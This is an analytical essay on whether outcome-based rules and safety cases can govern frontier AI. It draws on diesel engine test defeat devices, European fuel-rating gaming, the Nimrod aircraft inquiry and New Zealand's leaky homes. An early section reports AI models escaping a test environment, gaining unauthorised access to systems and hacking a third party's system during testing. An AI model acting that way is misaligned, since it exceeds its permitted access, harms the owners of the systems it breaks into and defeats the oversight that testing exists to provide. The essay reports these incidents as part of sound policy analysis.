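Anthropic has also changed its threshold for help with novel weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant help but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be a better measure of danger, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something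 or because its models were about to cross it.

### How the assumptions have held up since 2024

The assumption that risks change quickly (A) looks stronger than it did in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, and that Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. When OpenAI wrote most of its framework in 2023, many of the dangers in it were still theoretical. Biological risk has changed too. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence for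 current models is "no longer certain", the radio station WDBO reported.

Safety practices (B) have matured unevenly. Anthropic's models already score near the top of its clearest capability tests, so those tests no longer measure improvements. But filters, access logs and deadlines for reporting incidents are now familiar enough for a regulator to specify, and the EU's Code already sets such deadlines. For these measures, regulators could now start the move from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommend.

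Developers still have the best access to their own systems and the most resources for safety work, which supports C, but they do not always find their own failures. Anthropic learned only through an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models. These included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, which was running without filters that block dangerous biological content.

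The evidence for misaligned incentives (D) has grown. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic in effect justified dropping its promise to pause by saying that competition made the promise unwise. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies do not always follow these incentives. The planned share sales also suggest that the leading companies can bear regulatory uncertainty (G), though smaller entrants might find it harder.

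Regulators' lack of information (E) is now less of a problem in Europe, at least in law, because the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself. In the United States, Axios reported in August that companies briefed on the federal testing scheme still did not know how long reviews would take or who would have access to their models. Legal access also has limits. For eleven months, Anthropic did not know about the missing filters, so it could not have told a regulator about them.

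A skilled reader can find serious weaknesses in a developer's argument without having to write the rules that the developer should have followed. The best evidence for this comes from outside government. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on whether AI could automate research and development. METR had access to some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, a survey about how people used the model had too small a sample, and its questions were not detailed enough, to reveal much about the overall level of risk.

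But METR is a specialist evaluator, it examined one section of one report with the company's cooperation, and it had no power to block anything. A regulator would have to do the same for every major release by every frontier developer, and be willing to say no. The European AI Office, the regulator best placed to try, has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so F, the most important of the seven assumptions, remains the least tested.

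## The case that such rules invite weak arguments and capture

METR showed that a skilled outsider can find flaws in a developer's safety argument. Critics of outcome-based rules doubt that a regulator will do so year after year. The regulator relies on information from the firm, reads an argument the firm has chosen, and applies a standard with no fixed threshold. It faces more trouble for refusing approval than for granting it, and it has to deal with the same few firms again next year. Any of these pressures can lead an honest official to accept a weak case.

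### The firm holds the information

A regulator that doubts the filters on the virus model would have to ask the developer how many attacks it tried and which ones succeeded. Even an honest answer may be incomplete, as Anthropic's February report was when it missed the contractors' unfiltered chats.

Some firms lie to regulators about their test results. Engine makers submit emission test data to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In a consent decree with the truck maker Hino Motors, EPA (2026) alleges that the company regularly altered such data for over a decade. The case covers about 105,000 highway diesel engines.

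Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has written the most developed critique of outcome-based rules. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that such a rule works only as well as the regulator can monitor outcomes. Regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars were breaking emission limits only because a small non-profit had paid a university researcher to test two of them on the road.

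Firms know more than regulators under any kind of rule, as supporters point out, but regulators can check compliance with some prescriptive rules without the firm's help. For example, an inspector can measure the overlap in a wall's underlay without the builder. This advantage may be smaller for AI, because a regulator enforcing a rule such as "log all traffic" would still depend on the developer's own systems to see whether any traffic was missing.

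### How diesel engines passed the test

In the 1990s, US rules limited heavy truck engines' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form harmful ozone. Manufacturers could choose how to meet the limit. The EPA checked engines in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and load that resembled city driving.

The manufacturers programmed their engines to meet the limit under those conditions. Once a truck had been on the open road for some time, its onboard computer changed the settings to save fuel, and emissions rose. The EPA counted 1.3 million such engines from seven companies, which emitted up to three times the NOx limit then in force. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons and write that it may have contributed to over 4,100 premature deaths. In October 1998 the companies agreed to penalties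 of $83.4 million, and EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement* puts their total cost at more than $1 billion.

Volkswagen later used the same method for nearly seven years. Its cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times the permitted level on the road.

*The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Nash's full study of the truck engines, concludes that flexibility "facilitates, if not invites" this behaviour. A firm that may choose its own method will look for the cheapest one that satisfies the regulator. If the regulator sees only the test, the cheapest method is often to pass the test and change as little else as possible. Truck buyers also had a reason to prefer the result, because the programming improved fuel economy by 4 to 8%, according to the EPA's estimate.

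The manufacturers disputed this account. They argued that the limit applied only to the test conditions, according to *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004), an article partly funded by Caterpillar, one of the manufacturers. The companies also alleged that the EPA had known about the programming and tacitly approved it. Volvo said that European test results presented at a meeting attended by EPA officials had made the effect plain by 1994. A senior California regulator said in 1997 that he would have liked low emissions however the engines ran, "but they weren't required to do that". The companies settled, so no court ruled on their arguments.

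If the manufacturers were right, the episode is arguably stronger evidence against outcome-based rules, because trucks could legally pollute far more than the limit appeared to allow.

However, the engine rule set a numerical limit on a fixed test, and neither B4(1) nor the EU's Code works that way. If an engine maker had been required to argue that its trucks were clean in normal use, it would have had to address their emissions on the highway or lie about them. The diesel cases are therefore better evidence against treating a test result as the outcome than against asking firms for arguments. They apply directly to building rules that rely on product tests, and would apply equally to an AI law that accepted a benchmark score as proof of safety.

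### What happened when Europe raised the stakes

A scandal shows that some firms cheated, but not how far an industry's results have drifted from reality. *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2016) measured this drift for fuel consumption in European cars. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Their setting was close to a natural experiment. Before 2007 no European policy depended directly on the official laboratory rating, although new cars had to show it on their labels. That year the EU announced a limit on average carbon emissions, which it phased in from 2012 to 2015, and several countries began to tax cars by their ratings. The laboratory procedure stayed the same, but a bad result now cost much more. A typical carmaker that left its models unchanged would have faced fines of about €1,250 per car.

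Reynaert and Sallee used records from a Dutch fuel-card company to measure how much fuel cars consumed on the road. At each fill-up, the card recorded the amount of fuel, and the driver typed in the odometer reading. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had about 24 million fill-ups by more than 266,000 drivers. They compared each model's actual consumption with its official rating.

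Cars released in 1998 used about 8% more fuel than their ratings indicated, according to the appendix to Reynaert and Sallee's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, the published version of the study. The gap was still under 13% for 2006 models, but it then widened almost every year and reached 53% for 2014 models. By then, every manufacturer had met the EU target, which became fully binding a year later. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

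Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could inflate the gap in every year, but it does not easily explain the steep rise after 2007. The data also cannot show how the carmakers did it, so Reynaert and Sallee rely on press and industry accounts of test cars with special tyres, taped seams and no wing mirrors. The rules did not expressly forbid such changes, and the carmakers funded the outside facilities that ran the tests.

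Buyers had little reason to object to the gaming. Honest compliance would have made cars more expensive, and in one of the study's simulations gaming left buyers about €200 better off per car, even though it misled them about fuel costs. A developer's customers may be just as tolerant of weak biological filters, because the filters protect other people and sometimes block harmless questions.

Reynaert and Sallee argue that a fuel tax would be easier to enforce because drivers pay it on the fuel they burn, so a laboratory result that understates fuel use does not reduce the tax. They do not recommend a prescriptive rule.

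### The Nimrod safety case

A firm that has to submit an argument can choose which dangers to discuss, what evidence to include and how hard to look for problems. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, is the best-known official account of this going wrong.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the aircraft in March 2005. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Nimrod Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

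In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft missed the danger. The air and ground crews who knew the aircraft best had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. It left 40% of the risks open or without proper safeguards, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel ran close to hot pipes. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

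The Review traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who start from that belief look for reasons to support it. Haddon-Cave found the same habit in military safety cases generally. He also found documents padded to justify invoices, and audits that checked the process instead of the substance. A former railway inspector had told an earlier inquiry, into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

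Haddon-Cave also listed traps identified by Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York. In an "apologetic" safety case, the authors know that something does not work as intended but argue that this is acceptable, to avoid a redesign that would cost too much. Kelly also warned that organisations often have people who can build a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

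The Nimrod case is strong evidence that writing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. It is only weak evidence of capture, because the Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft and had commissioned the document, so the manufacturer was not trying to win approval from a reluctant regulator. The Review blamed "incompetence, complacency and cynicism". It also examined a safety case that had failed, and nobody knows how many other safety cases led engineers to fix a fault in time.

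Supporters of safety cases can add that the written document made the failure visible, because it listed the open risks and Haddon-Cave could count them. A ticked box would not have recorded those risks. But the officials who signed off the document in 2005 could have counted them too.

Haddon-Cave has called safety cases "invaluable" and did not want to abolish them. The *Nimrod Review* recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", to discourage the assumption of safety, and recommended that the regulator and the armed forces write them instead of industry. In a statement on the Review, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted with approval that the ministry had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations.

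The recommendation to stop industry from writing the safety cases conflicts with the AI proposals, in which the developer writes its own. But Haddon-Cave objected largely to authors who were remote from the aircraft in use. An AI developer usually runs the model it sells, so its staff resemble both the manufacturer and the ground crew.

### What safety engineers find wrong with AI safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compared research on AI safety cases with practice in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. They found that AI researchers had adopted the name and much of the vocabulary of safety cases but left out much of the method.

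Feakins and colleagues mainly object that most published safety cases for AI start too late. Engineers are supposed to start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI cases begin after the developer has built the model, and justify its release on the grounds that tests have not found anything bad. They contrast this with aircraft engines, where tests such as bird strikes matter, but an engine is safe because its designers made many earlier decisions that reduced the danger. For the virus model, a safety case started at the design stage would have to cover what biological material the developer put into the training data, and why, as well as how well the filters performed at the end.

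They also found gaps in the reasoning. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is backed by evidence but no explanation of why that evidence is enough. A reader of such a case can confirm that the tests took place but cannot see what the developer thinks they prove.

Another problem arises when someone decides which dangers the argument must address. Some researchers count only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. That leaves out, for example, the psychological harm that a model might do by telling users what they want to hear. Feakins and colleagues ask who should make this choice if a regulator is going to evaluate the result. If the firm makes it, the firm can write a flawless case that leaves out important dangers.

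These gaps weaken one of the main reasons advocates give for using safety cases, which is their long use in dangerous industries. That history lends little support to a method that omits what those industries do. Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, because they think a safety case should remain specific to its context and change with it. This objection also applies to the plan that Buhl and colleagues propose. It seems less persuasive than the others, since a regulator that could never settle a question would have to argue it again with every developer.

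The paper reviews research proposals, many of them deliberately simplified, rather than cases that developers have submitted to a regulator. It shows that the published methods leave room for weak arguments, but it does not show that any official has accepted one.

Its remedy is a fuller safety case. Feakins and colleagues sketch one as a diagram, in which a reader can trace each claim down to its evidence and challenge any step. That works only if the reader can follow the argument, and Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams of this kind that were yards long. He warned that complexity offers false comfort. In the same speech, he quoted an earlier paper by Kelly and Ibrahim Habli on the "illusion of truth" that such pictures can create. Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

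### Why refusing is harder than approving

Suppose the regulator has read the case for the virus model and thinks the filters are probably not good enough. Under the EU's Code, the regulator would have to explain why a risk is unacceptable when the developer has judged it acceptable by its own criteria. The developer will have experts who disagree with the regulator. A building inspector who finds an overlap of 60 mm where the rule requires 75 mm does not have to make such an argument.

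The regulator could set a more precise standard, such as a maximum test score, but firms could then game the test. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* points out that if a rule defined the result so narrowly that only one method could achieve it, the rule would lose its advantage over one that named the method.

How much a vague standard weakens the regulator depends on who bears the burden of proof, which Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, includes among the ways outcome-based rules differ. Doubt about the meaning of "acceptable" mostly hurts a firm that must persuade the regulator before releasing its product, but it helps a firm that can go ahead unless the regulator proves a breach. Buhl and colleagues would put the burden on the developer, whereas the EU's rules leave more of it with the regulator.

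Officials also face quicker consequences for wrongly refusing a product than for wrongly approving one. After a wrongful refusal, the firm loses money at once, knows whom to blame and has lawyers to contest the decision. After a wrongful approval, the harm usually takes time to appear. The Nimrod crashed nearly 18 months after its safety case was finished. The truck engines ran for years before the EPA sued, and nobody can name the people whose deaths the extra ozone hastened. By the time the harm appears, the official who approved the product may have moved to another job.

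The EPA's history partly fits this account. Morriss and colleagues note that the agency had never used its power to shut down the car industry. In 1985 it adopted a rule that let manufacturers pay a penalty and sell engines that missed a standard, as long as emissions stayed below an upper limit. A regulator whose only sanction is a ban may never use it, so a smaller penalty can make enforcement more likely, though critics could call the rule a way to avoid rejecting engines that miss the standard. The US export controls on Anthropic's models show that governments do sometimes intervene, but those controls did not involve rejecting a safety argument.

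### When the checker becomes a partner

A regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a few companies, meet the same people repeatedly, and need their cooperation to learn how the models work. Once it had accepted a company's reasoning for one model, it could not reject similar reasoning for the next without admitting that it might have been wrong before. Officials could gradually start helping companies improve their arguments instead of checking whether the arguments are true.

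The EPA had this kind of relationship with the engine makers. Negotiators took four months to agree on the 1985 penalty rule. In 1995 the agency, California's air regulator and the manufacturers signed a statement of principles. The manufacturers accepted a large cut in NOx from 2004 models, and the EPA agreed not to tighten its limits on soot. The EPA called this "an historic agreement". If Volvo's account is correct, EPA officials had already seen results that revealed the effect of the programming.

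Three years later, however, the EPA sued all seven manufacturers, which together made more than 95% of US heavy-duty diesel engines, and obtained what was then the largest civil penalty in environmental law. A captured regulator would be unlikely to do that. Morriss and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the agency used a lawsuit to impose new rules without the usual public procedure. Their funding is a reason for caution, but the penalty is a matter of record. The engine case therefore supports the worry about gaming much better than the worry about capture. Checkers who depend on a firm for their fees, as some building certifiers do, would be a harder test of whether such rules resist capture.

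### What evidence would settle the dispute

Coglianese does not reject outcome-based rules outright. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* concedes that fraud, gaming and conflict can arise with any kind of regulation, though outcome-based rules may make some of them more likely. It also warns of tunnel vision. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open, and adults found them so difficult that many left them open. An AI rule that measured only harmful answers could similarly encourage developers to make models refuse harmless questions.

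Regulators still have to check for violations when rules are more specific. The law already prohibited the kind of device that Volkswagen used. The prohibition made the company easier to punish, but it took road tests to expose the violation. Specific rules are also open to capture, since industry can lobby over their wording.

Coglianese describes the case for outcome-based rules as largely theoretical, and the case against them has a similar weakness. The research on diesel engines and fuel ratings shows that firms gamed tests, but does not compare them with similar firms under a prescriptive rule. A fair comparison would change only the form of the rule, keep the same product and checkers, and use data that the firms did not control, such as the Dutch fuel records. The critics would be right if prescriptive rules produced clearly better results with the same checkers, but if results improved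 mainly when the checkers did, the form of the rule would matter less than either side supposes.

A government could also run an experiment on reviewers. It could give one group safety cases with planted flaws, such as an unmentioned route around the filters, and give another group a checklist for the same systems. Comparing the flaws each group found would show whether reviewers catch more by reading an argument or by using a checklist. The government could then repeat the exercise with equally skilled reviewers whose future work depended on the developer. If they found as many flaws as the others but approved more models, that would point to capture.

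The European AI Office could provide evidence sooner by publishing how often it questions a developer's justification, what changes as a result, and whether later incidents involve risks it had accepted. A low rate of objections would mean little by itself, because it could reflect sound justifications or timid reviewers. Serious incidents caused by flaws that were visible in accepted reports would support the critics' argument.

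## New Zealand's leaky homes and whether the form of the rule was to blame

New Zealand switched to an outcome-based building code on 1 January 1993, and within a few years thousands of new homes were rotting. House styles, materials, training and inspection changed in the same period, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the code's form. The code made it easy to introduce untried types of wall. The damage spread because the guidance on rain was thin, councils accepted weak evidence, and the people who could have stopped the leaks took years to learn of them. British Columbia had a similar disaster under rules that were probably more prescriptive.

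### Why the walls rotted

From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand's cities. It had smooth walls, enclosed balconies and no eaves, which allowed a larger house on an expensive plot. The walls usually had "monolithic" cladding, made of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene and finished to look seamless. It was often face-sealed, meaning its outer coating and the sealant in its joints had to keep out all the rain.

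In February 2002 the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, appointed a three-person inquiry led by Don Hunn, a former head of the public service. The inquiry's findings, in Hunn, Bond and Kernohan's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (2002), explain the failure roughly as follows:

1. Builders fixed rigid panels to timber frames. The timber shrank as it dried, heat affected the panels and the frame differently, and wind and earthquakes moved both.
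2. This movement opened the joints between panels and around windows and balconies, sometimes surprisingly soon.
3. Rain entered through the openings. Many junctions had poor flashings (strips that lead water away from a joint) or none at all.
4. The water soaked into the frame and could not easily get out, because there was often no drained cavity behind the cladding.
5. Fungi grew in the damp timber. From 1995 builders often used untreated timber, which seemed to rot faster. The inquiry saw houses in which large parts of the frame had rotted within two years of construction.

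Older houses let in some rain too, but they had several defences, so a single leak seldom ruined the frame. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) describes how decisions made at different times and for different reasons removed these defences one by one.

| Defence | What it did | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Eaves | Kept much of the rain off the wall | Fashion, and developers' wish to fit more floor space within planning limits |
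| Flashings | Led water away from joints and windows | Reliance on sealant, which the official guidance accepted for joints |
| A way out for water | Let the wall drain and dry | Cladding fixed directly to the frame, which councils approved as an alternative solution |
| Treated timber | Slowed decay if the wall got wet | A 1995 change to the timber standard, which allowed untreated pine |

Someone who assessed one change, assuming the other three defences were still in place, might have found little wrong with it. A treated frame in a leaking wall would have rotted more slowly, giving the owner more time to notice. An untreated frame behind a drained cavity would have stayed drier.

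Two of the four changes did not depend on the outcome-based route. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) traces the use of untreated pine to a revision of the national standard for timber treatment. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* (Easton, 2010) says nobody had realised that treating timber against wood-boring insects also helped to protect it from water. E2/AS1, the acceptable solution for external moisture, supported the reliance on sealant, and Hunn and colleagues saw much damage from that reliance. The timber standard and E2/AS1 both gave incorrect technical instructions, of the detailed kind that prescriptive regimes use.

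### How councils came to approve them

The official guidance did not cover most of the new claddings, so designers had to submit them as alternative solutions and satisfy the council "on reasonable grounds". Designers complained to the inquiry that councils made it hard to get alternative solutions approved, but Hunn and colleagues concluded that approval for monolithic cladding had in most cases become too easy.

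Councils had little to check a design against. The official verification method for the windows, doors and cladding of houses was nine lines long, and most of it referred to a single test standard. In practice, councils fell back on the code's general wording about "undue dampness" and damage.

Few councils had the skills to judge whether a new wall would meet that test, so they relied on appraisals, which are technical opinions on products. The leading supplier was BRANZ, the country's building research association. The 1991 Act had also created a stricter official route, accreditation by the Building Industry Authority. Councils had to accept this accreditation, and it protected them from liability. By 2002 the Authority had accredited only 11 products, none of them claddings. Manufacturers found the process slow and expensive, and had no reason to go through it when councils would accept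 an appraisal alone.

BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems. The inquiry knew of no specific tests of whether rain got through them, and the appraisals it reviewed did not mention the test standard named in the verification method. The appraisals often relied on the manufacturer's own trade literature. Recent certificates stated that the product would meet the code, or contribute to meeting it, if it was designed, installed and maintained as the certificate required. Councils were left to find out whether those conditions would be met, but their lawyers had advised them that an appraisal should count as reasonable grounds.

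The argument for approval was therefore weak even where every statement in the appraisal was true. The council needed to know whether a particular house would stay dry, but the evidence covered only a panel and not the joints around it.

Inspections during construction could have caught many of the faults, but the Act did not require any. Few inspectors checked the flashings before the cladding hid them, and people told the inquiry more than once that the going rate for inspection fees was too low to cover this check. Some councils judged staff by how quickly they issued consents. The Act also let private certifiers compete with councils for the work. Large sites could have more than 50 subcontractors, and often nobody made sure that the window installer's work fitted the cladder's.

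The evidence of regulatory capture is weaker. Some people told the inquiry that local politicians' desire to attract developers might be compromising standards, but Hunn and colleagues described their evidence of perverse incentives as largely anecdotal. Lack of skill, time and test results could explain most of the approvals even if no inspector had been captured. Pressure to keep costs down, from government policy as well as from builders, made these problems worse. An official guide to the Act gave "minimise compliance costs" as an underlying philosophy.

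### Why the warnings travelled slowly

Rot inside a wall can go unnoticed for years. The Ministry of Justice's *HayvDodds Decision* describes a house that builders had substantially finished by June 1994 and that the council certified as complying with the code in March 1997. The house had changed hands at least three times before anyone noticed a leak in the lounge, in June 2002. Builders had kept putting up houses during those eight years. Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built in about 2000, whose systemic defects were discovered only in 2024.

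People who did find leaks had reasons to keep quiet. Owners feared their homes would lose value, and builders feared having to pay for repairs. Owners and builders settled many disputes out of court under confidentiality agreements, so the public record did not grow as the number of cases rose. Zuccollo and Hensen add that a builder who saw one leak would probably have replaced the faulty part without suspecting that the whole design was unsound.

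The Building Industry Authority was the body best placed to connect these cases. In 1995 it reviewed the inspection procedures of North Shore City Council, in the Auckland area, and gave them what the council later called a clean bill of health. In July 2001 a building inspection company, Prendos, wrote to the responsible minister about moisture behind modern claddings. The next month the Authority's staff asked in a memo whether it would wait "until someone loses their life from the collapse of a balcony". The board decided against a ministerial inquiry, according to papers reported by the NZ Herald. The opposition released these papers to attack the minister, so they may be selective, but they show that the Authority's staff understood the danger.

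According to the Authority's own timeline, published by the news site Scoop, its chief executive concluded in August 2001 that an "information vacuum" was holding up progress, and no council or private certifier had reported a problem that called for regulatory action. But the councils and certifiers had approved these walls and could be liable for them, so their silence was weak evidence that the walls were sound. The Authority appointed the Hunn inquiry in February 2002 and formally told the minister about the problem on 30 April. Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* records that the Authority's chairman later apologised for the delay but maintained that any earlier information would have been anecdotal.

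Warnings from abroad were available much sooner. Vancouver stopped most construction with one common type of face-sealed cladding in January 1996. Two months later North Carolina adopted guidelines that effectively ended the use of a similar type, and from 1997 it required drainage inside such walls. New Zealand had begun to allow untreated frames only in 1995. Hunn and colleagues found that people in the industry had been reluctant to believe that New Zealand's products or practices could be seriously inadequate.

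### How large the damage was

The best figures available in 2002 came from Prendos, which had inspected 287 homes for prospective buyers. About 60% of them let in an unacceptable amount of moisture. The sample was not random, and some of the homes were built before the 1920s, so the figure does not measure the effect of the new code.

The Hunn inquiry roughly estimated that repairs to apartments built over a decade would cost between NZ$120 million and NZ$240 million. It assumed that half of those with monolithic cladding needed repairs costing NZ$20,000 each. Critics told the inquiry that the estimate might be too high.

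Seven years later the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) produced a far larger estimate for the government. Layton reports PwC's consensus forecast that 42,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 would fail, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000. The estimated total cost, including legal and other transaction costs, was NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. That is about NZ$270,000 per home, more than 13 times the repair cost the inquiry had assumed. Easton puts NZ$11.3 billion at 6% of New Zealand's annual output and cites estimates as high as NZ$33 billion.

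### Who paid

New Zealand law made everyone whose negligence had contributed to a leaking home "jointly and severally" liable, so an owner could recover the whole loss from any one of them. Suppose a court awarded an owner NZ$300,000 and found the builder 60% responsible, the designer 20% and the council 20%. The council would end up paying NZ$60,000 if the builder and the designer could both pay their shares, but the full NZ$300,000 if neither firm still existed.

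The firms that owners might have sued often no longer existed. The Hunn inquiry found, in a final section excerpted by the journalist Andrew Laxon, that nothing stopped developers or builders from liquidating a company once a project was complete, and that evidence of the practice "abounds". Councils could raise money through local property taxes, so they were often the last party left to sue. In March 2010 the Court of Appeal confirmed that councils owed a duty of care to owners, including those who did not live in the building.

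North Shore City Council tried to pass some of the cost to the Building Industry Authority. The council argued that an accurate review in 1995 would have led it to improve its inspections, and that the Authority should have corrected the review after learning of weathertightness problems in 1998. vLex's *The BIA and leaky buildings* explains that the Supreme Court rejected the claim. The judges agreed that harm from poor work by the Authority was arguably foreseeable, but the majority held that the Authority's relationship with the council and the homeowners was not close enough to create a duty of care. The Authority therefore bore little or no legal liability for the system's failure, although it oversaw the whole system.

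Under a rescue scheme that Parliament passed in 2011, central government and a participating council each paid 25% of the approved repair cost. The owner paid the other half and gave up the right to sue the government or the council. Owners whose homes failed more than ten years after the work could not sue at all, and insurers did not cover gradual rot.

A guarantee scheme might have spread the loss more fairly and exposed it sooner, because an insurer that keeps paying for the same fault has a reason to investigate. New Zealand had run a Building Performance Guarantee Corporation until 1987. The commission that designed the 1991 reforms proposed a compulsory guarantee for new houses and called it an integral part of the system, but the government dropped it, along with a proposed requirement for waterproofing to prevent building materials from deteriorating. Supporters of outcome-based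 rules can fairly say that New Zealand never tried the regime its designers had proposed. But a government that wants cheaper regulation has a motive to adopt the flexible parts of such a plan and leave out the costly ones.

The threat of liability did not make councils careful, although in the end they had more to lose than almost anyone. The bills came years after the approvals, and the staff who had signed the consents did not pay them. Layton and Zuccollo and Hensen worry that the rescue made this worse, because people may take bigger risks if they expect taxpayers to cover a large enough loss.

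### Whether any building that met the code leaked

MBIE's *Weathertight homes*, an official account of the crisis, calls it a regulatory failure but also states that the affected houses "did not comply" with the Building Code. If so, no house that met the code leaked. That could suggest that the code was sound and only the people applying it failed, though MBIE does not draw this conclusion. The main part of the Hunn report does not say that the affected houses failed to comply, and it criticises the code's moisture and durability provisions as vague.

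The statement is close to true by definition. The code required walls to keep out water that could damage the building, so any wall that let in enough rain to rot its frame did not comply. Mumford makes the same point and concludes that the councils had misjudged these buildings. But the statement would be just as true if every new house had rotted, so it is not evidence that the code worked.

There are two exceptions, and neither helps the code's defenders much. One concerns maintenance. The durability clause, as quoted by the Building Industry Authority (2004), requires parts of a building to keep performing "with only normal maintenance", so a wall could leak without breaching the code if its owner had neglected it. Most manufacturers' small print called for the coating and sealant to be inspected and cleaned at least once a year, but the Hunn inquiry found that most homeowners did not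 know this.

The other exception is a building that followed the official guidance, which councils had to accept as proof of compliance. If a builder sealed a joint as E2/AS1 allowed and the joint later leaked, the house could have legally complied while its frame rotted. Even one such house would make the claim false, but it is unclear how many there were, since most monolithic claddings were alternative solutions.

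A fairer measure of the regime is how many of the buildings it approved later leaked. By that measure it failed badly, because many of the owners who came to the inquiry had certificates of compliance for their homes.

### Whether the reform was still worth it

Two sets of economists doubt that the 1991 reform left New Zealand worse off overall. Layton points out that PwC estimated the cost of repairing leaky homes, which is different from the net cost of changing the rules. Some homes would have leaked anyway, and the reform may also have made building cheaper. Layton adjusts PwC's figure in steps:

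| Step | Result (NZ$ billion) |
|---|---|
| PwC's estimate in 2008 prices | 11.3 |
| Convert to 1991 prices, since home-building prices had risen by 102% | 5.6 |
| Discount at 8% a year, with repairs spread evenly from 1993 to 2020 | 1.9 |
| Subtract 23% for leaks that would have occurred under the old rules | 1.46 |
| Remove sales tax, which transfers money without using up resources | 1.30 |
| Add 10% for buildings other than homes | 1.43 |

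Discounting gives less weight to costs that fall further in the future. Between 1993 and 2005, New Zealand put up buildings worth NZ$77.44 billion in 1991 prices, and NZ$1.43 billion is about 1.8% of that. Layton concludes that the reform could have paid for itself if it raised building productivity by more than about 1.8% on average over those years.

Zuccollo and Hensen repeat this threshold as 1.8% "per annum", which is far more demanding. An industry that gained an extra 1.8% in productivity every year would be about 26% ahead after 13 years. Reaching Layton's average gain would take extra growth of only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

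But Layton's threshold looks too low. Layton discounts the cost of repairs back to 1991 but apparently not the value of the buildings. Discounting both, and assuming construction was spread evenly over the 13 years, raises the threshold to about 3.5%. It would rise further, to about 7%, if the true repair bill was NZ$23 billion, a figure that Mosley cites for 89,000 buildings. Layton also leaves out illness and distress, which are hard to price.

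We do not know whether the industry achieved a gain of even 3.5%. Layton calls the benefit hard to quantify and does not measure it. The calculation is therefore a good reason not to treat NZ$11.3 billion as the cost of the reform, but it does not show that the reform's benefits exceeded its costs.

Even if there was a net benefit, the leaks may have been avoidable. Layton accepts that New Zealand would have been much better off with the innovation but without the rot. Builders told the Hunn inquiry that flashings and a way for walls to drain would have added little to the cost of a new building. A regime that required both could still have allowed new claddings.

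### Whether the old rules would have prevented it

May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, argues that choosing outcome-based rules did not in itself cause the leaks. Moisture causes trouble in wet climates under any rules, and builders try new materials under prescriptive rules too. May thinks the leaks would also have occurred under New Zealand's old code, but that officials would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. May blames how New Zealand ran the new regime, with little central oversight, poorly trained certifiers and too much faith in the market. Developers could build where the local council was lenient or choose a private certifier, which led to a race to the bottom.

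British Columbia provides the main evidence for this view. According to the Hunn report, developers built 800 condominium complexes of three or four storeys in Vancouver between 1980 and 1995, and more than half of them leaked. The leaks affected an estimated 50,000 homes. Repairs cost C$35,000 to C$40,000 for a unit worth C$150,000, and the builders' warranty scheme collapsed. The causes were much the same as in New Zealand, including missing flashings and walls that could not drain.

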